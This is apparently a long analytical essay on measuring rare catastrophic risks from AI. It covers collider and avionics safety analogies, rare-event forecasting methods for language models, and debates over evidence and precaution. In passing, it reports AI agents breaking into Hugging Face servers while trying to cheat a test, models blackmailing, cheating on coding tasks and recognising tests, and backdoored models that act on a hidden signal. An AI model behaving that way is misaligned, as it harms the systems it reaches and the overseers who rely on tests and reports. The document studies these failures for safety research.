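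Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect match for those in the collider. A cosmic ray hits matter that is nearly at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. The collider smashes two beams together head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough to stay. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addresses this difference with a series of arguments. Several physical theories imply that black holes made in such collisions would decay almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made. If they were both stable and uncharged, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to have caught them. Any black hole able to consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would have destroyed those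 stars long before they reached their known ages.

Each layer matters only if the previous one fails, and the last relies on observations of stars that anyone can make. Those stars are so far away that our existence never depended on their survival, which avoids most of the dispute about the anthropic shadow. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gave no number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk, and objects that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. The objection is correct, because no human argument is reliable to one part in 10<sup>40</sup>.

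Ord and colleagues could point to an error in the safety report for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven. The report used an argument with about 30 steps to put the probability of one danger below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the report had ignored how our own survival affects the evidence, though on Thomas's view of survival that may not have been much of a flaw. For the new collider, suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues wanted to see an argument for a figure that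 low.

Much of the evidence that particle colliders are safe comes from the natural record, since white dwarfs have survived long bombardment by cosmic rays. That evidence would hold even if physicists were wrong about how black holes decay. It even covers some dangers that nobody has thought of, as long as cosmic rays would have triggered them too.

Language models have no equivalent of cosmic rays, because nothing in nature has been running similar systems at higher capability for billions of years. A handful of model generations does little to limit the risk if a developer's theory is wrong. AI developers could still layer their safety arguments in the same way. Bowman says that Anthropic originally planned three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that people would notice and stop it if it tried. If each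 had a 20% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8%. But if one common cause had a 10% chance of defeating all three, that chance would be at least 10%. A model's ability to recognise tests could be such a cause, because developers use tests to support all three arguments.

Anthropic found that the plan didn't work for its current models. It instead described nine routes to catastrophe and defended a few dozen smaller claims about them. Bowman described the result as a first attempt at a misalignment safety case, but Anthropic chose the weaker name "risk report" because in related fields a safety case often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics.

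Ord and colleagues suggest testing a theory that predicts a tiny risk of catastrophe by counting smaller accidents and comparing the count with what the theory predicts, a check that doesn't take decades. An engineer whose equations correctly predict cracks and vibrations has earned some trust about the risk of collapse. Anthropic's audits, by contrast, had not led it to expect misbehaviour as serious as its models' break-ins in 2026.

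## Can tests measure failures too rare to have been seen?

Long before AI developers did, aircraft engineers had to show that software almost never fails. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

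By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on 1,000 of them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that only just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

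Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli took an experimental program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as the first six bugs were removed, and assumed it would keep improving at that rate. Even then, finding the 23rd bug, the last one that had to be removed, would take about 340,000 years.

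They allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day but testers can try a new input every tenth of a second, testing takes only about 1.3 years. This exception helps little with language models, because a test reply takes about as much computing as a real one, and users send billions of messages a week.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They thought their basic message was still valid but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made far more testing possible. The remaining doubts were increasingly about whether the simulated conditions were right and whether testers could trust the method used to check the program's answers.

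### Replaying real conversations

Both doubts apply to the most direct way of testing a chatbot at scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then counts the bad replies.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared such forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated conditions differed from the real ones. On average, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's,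 but they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. One advantage of replaying conversations is that models rarely take them for tests.

But the method can only count failures that appear in the simulated conversations, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens in one conversation in ten million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. At the earlier estimate of 1.8 billion ChatGPT conversations a week, users would run into it about 180 times a week.

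### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

With a language model, testers can also measure how close a passed test came to failing. The model picks its words at random, according to probabilities that its developer can read. A query that gets a refusal may therefore have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting dangerous instructions instead. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*, and use it to forecast failures that no test has produced:

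1. Calculate *p* for each test query. For one exact sentence, this means multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. For a broader kind of answer, it means generating many replies and counting.
2. Turn each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use.

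The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one that gives a straight line on this plot. The logarithm of *p* then shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

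| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a bad reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a failure about one time in ten.

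Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The team also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of about a factor of 20 when they started from 1,000 test queries.

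The researchers then gave a model various jobs and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing the bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no test prompt had yet made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful.

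The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold. Jones and colleagues think the method could reach billions of queries, since that extends the line only a little further on a logarithmic scale. But the line's slope is estimated from ten points, and a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the prediction the further the line is extended, much as a small error in the tail exponent does. The line might also bend beyond the range of the data.

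Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found the forecasts much less reassuring on real users' prompts. They forecast the highest chance that a reply to a prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

One explanation they give is that real use may include a rare kind of query that the test lacks. In their password game, where a model had to keep a password secret, most prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract it, and 0.32% were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised attacks, while the 891 prompts standing in for real use usually contained at least one. The ten highest test scores then came only from ordinary attempts, so no better way of fitting a line to them could have accounted for the optimised attacks.

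Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model on many such games so that its riskiest prompts would fall closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold for new passwords and also made leaks far less likely. The idea is promising for kinds of attack that developers already have examples of. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn, much as Anthropic did about training on its own misalignment test, that a model may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

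### Making failures common

Another approach, importance sampling, is to make a rare failure more common and then correct the estimate. Suppose one reply in a million is harmful. Testers build an altered model in which each harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely, so about one reply in 100 is harmful. If they see five harmful replies in 500, they divide that 1% rate by 10,000 and recover the original rate of one in a million. In practice, testers correct for each reply separately, using its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

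Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to observe any failures. They used both to estimate how often random inputs would make a chosen token (a word or fragment of one) the most likely output of tiny models. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

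The paper's main alternative, activation extrapolation, records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these records that would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

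Importance sampling did better on average. One version, which adjusted each position in the input separately, worked best on the smaller models and on Spanish text. Another, which allowed for interactions between positions, worked best on the larger models, on strings of hexadecimal characters and on prompts with a pattern to complete.

That ranking has since become less secure. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates on the same models and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, because it never found an input that produced them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into more likely stages, so that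 a one-in-a-billion event might become nine successive one-in-ten steps. It was usually the most accurate when errors in both directions counted about equally, but activation extrapolation scored best when underestimates counted much more. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems more appropriate for catastrophes, although estimates that are always high are a poor guide to which risks need attention.

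Importance sampling now works on whole answers from much larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without trying to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each question once, using its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times with randomly sampled words, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For importance sampling, the team built unsafe versions of the models by shifting their internal activations, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

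This method is unreliable when the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. If half of the original's harmful answers take a form that the unsafe version almost never produces, most estimates will be about half the true figure, and the sample will give no sign of the error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) looks for an unsafe model that covers all the ways of failing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the problem by sampling only from the original model and putting more of the effort into unfinished answers that seem to be heading for failure. For the most dangerous behaviour, deliberately producing many failures could itself do harm.

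### Which catastrophes could a test measure?

These methods estimate how often a model produces some output, but not how much harm follows, which is the larger uncertainty when losses have a fat tail. Their frequency estimates are reliable only if testers can define the failure in advance and the test inputs resemble those in use. The forecasts also assume that the tail they extrapolate keeps the same shape beyond the test.

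Requests to a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon come closest to meeting these conditions. Testers know roughly what a dangerous answer contains, and they can use a measured probability to estimate how likely a persistent user is to get one. Someone who repeats a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of getting the answer. But Jones and colleagues generated their queries with a program that did not learn from refusals, whereas a determined attacker would. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

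Breaking into another company's servers, as happened at Hugging Face, is plainly a failure, but the inputs that lead to such a breach are hard to collect for a test. OpenAI's agents acted on one another's messages, which no collection of earlier conversations would have contained. Those messages also linked the agents' attempts, whereas the forecast of at least one failure in *n* queries treats each query as a separate chance. OpenAI has begun to simulate coding agents by having another model imitate their tools, but its replays cover work that employees had already given to an earlier model.

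Quiet sabotage of research is hard to define well enough to count. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) make defining the event the first stage of any rare-event study. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could judge whether the event occurred, for instance by checking code for bugs. If one program in a million contains deliberate sabotage and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless programs, about 99% of its alarms will be false. If the judge can't recognise the sabotage, the estimate will be zero no matter how testers choose their samples.

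The conditions fail most completely for a model that behaves well until it meets a particular signal. Its scores on other inputs may give no hint of the signal, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from, and importance sampling would have to find the signal first. Wu and Hilton compare this kind of search to looking for an input that gives a chosen result from SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding one is hopeless, but the probability is easy to calculate by treating the function's results as random. They hope that methods based on activations could do something similar for models, using a range of test inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet. But even a correct finding that one random input in 10<sup>20</sup> sets off the behaviour would not show how soon it will happen if the signal is a phrase that somebody types on purpose, or a news event that every copy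 of the model reads about on the same day.

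## Does weak evidence of safety count as evidence of danger?

Weak evidence of safety is not evidence of danger. If a clean record barely changes the odds that AI is dangerous, it should barely change people's minds. A clean record could be evidence of danger only if a catastrophe would be evidence of safety. Earl Warren made this mistake when he treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that saboteurs were waiting to act.

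Suppose two readers are deciding whether AI carries a 5% annual risk of catastrophe or a negligible one of 0.01%. The worried reader starts by giving the 5% figure a 10% chance of being right, and the calm reader gives it 0.1%. Both then see the same events:

| What both readers see | Worried reader | Calm reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 0.1% |
| Four clean years | 8.3% | 0.08% |
| Fifty clean years | 0.9% | 0.008% |
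| Four clean years, then a catastrophe | 98% | 29% |

After four years without a catastrophe, the two readers' estimates still differ by a factor of a hundred. The worried reader would need about 92 such years to reach the calm reader's starting estimate, so their disagreement still comes almost entirely from their different starting estimates, which neither could have taken from the record.

Taleb's argument can still raise someone's estimate. If the worried reader had treated the four clean years as cutting the odds a hundredfold, that reader would have become as calm as the other one. Learning how little the record shows should then raise the estimate to 8.3%. The argument would have removed a bad reason for comfort, but it would not have given any reason for the original 10%.

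### An argument against every invention?

Taleb's argument seems to count against every new technology, since all of them have short records. It would have been a reason to reject the railway and the microwave oven when they were new. Most new technologies have turned out to be tolerable, so the argument is too broad.

The argument does apply to all of them, but it implies only that their early records were not enough to establish whether they were safe. People usually had other reasons for confidence. A new model of toaster has no record either, but a faulty one causes one kitchen fire at a time, and the manufacturer can recall the model after the first few. The objection therefore works against anyone who infers danger from a short record alone.

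A version of this question arises in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's friendly words are weak evidence of its aims, because developers trained it to say such things. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence.

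It is right to trust a coworker who brings cookies, but the cookies are little evidence of safety, since a poisoner would bring them too. We trust coworkers because people have had a great many of them and hardly any were poisoners. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting probability of danger, and people disagree about that probability for AI.

### How often have technologies caused catastrophes?

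One way to choose a starting probability is to count past catastrophes. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade (more than 80 million people today). He found eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these 17 events have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

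Among the larger events, the chance of a catastrophe was roughly inversely proportional to its size, so Steinhardt estimated a 0.2% chance per year of one that kills 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years. This relationship is a power law with a tail exponent of about 1. If it holds for even the largest catastrophes, those that kill more than 10% of humanity account for at least as many expected deaths as the more common ones that kill between 1% and 10%.

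Technology caused none of the 17 catastrophes, and Steinhardt says this should lower our starting probability that AI will cause one. Technological disasters had much smaller death tolls. But the finding depends partly on how one assigns causes. The Second World War counts as a war, although much of the killing required industrial weapons, and Steinhardt stresses that catastrophes tend to have several causes. His threshold is also so high that an industrial accident killing ten million people today would not reach it.

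One way to set the starting probability is to count past inventions. In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander considers a count of perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed everyone. From that record, the rule of three puts the chance that the next invention will kill everyone below about 3%, and Laplace's rule puts it at about 1%. Supporting the calm reader's 0.1% would take about 3,000 such inventions by the rule of three, or about 1,000 by Laplace's rule.

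Alexander then offers a rival count. About a dozen times, a human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time the older species disappeared, which suggests a figure near 100%. This count is weaker than it sounds, because some of the older species may have evolved into the newer ones, and Steinhardt warns that we might not want to call that kind of extinction a catastrophe. People who argue about AI call this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer with one that favours it.

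Combining the two comparisons doesn't settle the question, because the result depends almost entirely on how much AI resembles a new species, and neither count measures that. Under Laplace's rule, 12 disappearances out of 12 give a probability of about 93%. If successor species get 10% of the weight and inventions get the rest, the overall figure is about 10%. If successor species get only 1% of the weight, it is about 2%.

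Steinhardt's approach is more useful because he asks what past catastrophes had in common. Some, such as droughts, were enormous from the start. The others could grow, either because an organism copied itself among victims who had no defences against it or because people organised to seize land, resources or power. Most inventions can't do either. AI systems can copy themselves, and Steinhardt expected that developers could train them to coordinate in far larger groups than the 150 or so people that humans evolved to handle. By counting past catastrophes, he had estimated a 5% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he added 10 percentage points because of these abilities. OpenAI's agents have since formed a group of more than a thousand without anyone training them to. The extra 10 points are still his judgement, and someone who thought AI only superficially resembled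 past catastrophes could reasonably add much less.

### Warnings that no observation could refute

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no outcome could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They want it to make predictions about today's systems that could turn out to be false, though they don't need to see an unfriendly superintelligence before they believe in the danger. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. When such evidence seems to count against the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theory allowed for it all along.

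Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AI models as evidence for their theory of "alien drives". An online appendix to their book lists six kinds, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. They say these cases look just like what the theory predicts. They couldn't count bad behaviour in the theory's favour if it made good and bad behaviour equally likely. But if the theory does predict these cases, models that never did such things would have been evidence against it, which makes it more testable than Barnett and colleagues allow.

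Yudkowsky and Soares can give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour without contradicting themselves. Developers train models to be friendly, so friendliness is likely whatever a model's aims are, while misbehaviour that survives the training is more surprising. Suppose such misbehaviour had a 50% chance of appearing if models have alien aims and a 25% chance if they don't. Seeing it would double the odds that they have alien aims, while not seeing it would reduce those odds by only a third.

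Barnett and colleagues question the first of those two percentages. They say flattery, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so the list fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. This is a good reply to the claim that models are alien, but it is less reassuring about danger, because groups of people with human drives are responsible for much of Steinhardt's list.

The harder problem is the gap Yudkowsky and Soares describe between "before" and "after". They argue that an AI too weak to kill everyone can't show whether it would, and that once it is strong enough, any attempt would succeed. Their theory predicts a clean record right up to the end, so such a record can't count against it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through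 a similar middle stage in which developers can find and correct problems. They credit this process of finding and correcting problems with making OpenAI's models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Nobody can test a claim about a final catastrophe by waiting for it, but that doesn't make the claim false. Nobody can fully test the reassuring claim either, because it requires correction to keep working on systems powerful enough to resist it. Both theories also apply to the middle stage, and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 gives each side some support. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and Barnett and colleagues had named that kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks. But warning signs in May went unheeded, which weakens the case for relying on developers to correct their mistakes in time. To learn more from the next incident, both sides would have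 to say beforehand how often they expect such failures and how well they expect the fixes to work on stronger models.

### Deep uncertainty is not reassuring either

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat ignorance as a reason to expect safety. Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in a reply to a blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen, which The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone might imagine, and concluded that we should "take the plunge".

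Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that comforting. Listing a hundred ways the visit could end, only one of which kills everyone, wouldn't show that the risk is 1%. The outcomes aren't equally likely, and anyone could roughly halve the estimate by splitting each harmless outcome in two.

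He also rejects the idea that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. By his account, doctors said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study. Treating that lack of evidence as a sign of safety is another example of Taleb's round-trip fallacy.

Alexander is wrong to say that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or leave life much as it is, and those three outcomes can't each have a 50% chance. Total uncertainty is no more a reason for alarm than for calm. Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction, 33%, came from thinking about how AI might develop, so readers have to judge it by that reasoning.

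A more charitable reading is that Cowen was giving advice about what to do. Holding AI back would also have consequences that nobody can foresee, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour stopping. That is true, but it doesn't settle which mistakes people could recover from. Cowen would also object to relying on recent calm, since his essay says that most Americans alive today have lived in a bubble "outside of history", without radical technological change.

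### Deciding before the evidence is clear

Whether a government should take a precaution depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. Someone who puts the chance of the loss at 8% should pay for the precaution, but someone who puts the chance at 0.08% should not. If the loss would be $10 trillion, both should pay for it. Taleb can therefore recommend caution without claiming that disaster is likely.

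Evidence could narrow such disagreements, but it may arrive too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel likewise warned in July 2026 that governments may get clear evidence only when it is too late to use it.

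The dilemma doesn't settle whether to wait for clearer evidence. Waiting does little harm if small, visible failures come first, as they do with toasters. It could do great harm if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself, which is more likely when a few extreme events account for most of the losses. Bengio and colleagues add that a test that finds no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, since testers with limited time or access often miss faults.

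Politicians have sometimes asked for more evidence of such dangers than anyone can gather in advance. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that this standard neglects harms that have never happened. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times without disaster before its last launch. But NASA also had evidence of damaged seals, so the case is at least as good an argument for taking existing evidence seriously.

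Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more AI research with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, and they point out that several academics who called for evidence-based AI policy had ties to AI companies. But it is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. By 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

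Their best argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as whether they may release them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, commission outside risk assessments, protect whistleblowers or report incidents. Ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise treats gathering evidence as something to do alongside other measures, such as encouraging insurance.

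Process rules would also make a clean record stronger evidence of safety. If only one serious near miss in five becomes public, a year with no reports is compatible with five times as many near misses as under full reporting. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, state law did not require the company to report it. Developers may object that paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They are probably too quick to call the burden of registering a model negligible, but the information would be useful to people whether or not they are worried about the risk.

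The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of catastrophic predictions but also want better evidence. Casper and colleagues quote them as saying it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society better able to absorb shocks and recover. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

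In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, track whether AI can automate AI research, to give early warning of its effects. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written. Kapoor and his colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

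People with very different starting probabilities can support resilience, because hospitals and power grids that recover quickly are useful whatever goes wrong. But people who decline to estimate the risk still have to decide how much to spend and when a drastic measure would be justified. Anyone who rules such measures out is assuming that the risk is low enough not to justify them, whether or not they put a number on it.

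Narayanan and Kapoor say their 2025 essay describes what they see as the median outcome. When tails are fat, the median is a poor guide to expected harm. In Cirillo and Taleb's list of wars, the average death toll was more than 25 times the median. Someone could accept everything the essay predicts about the median outcome and still think that most of the expected harm comes from far worse outcomes.
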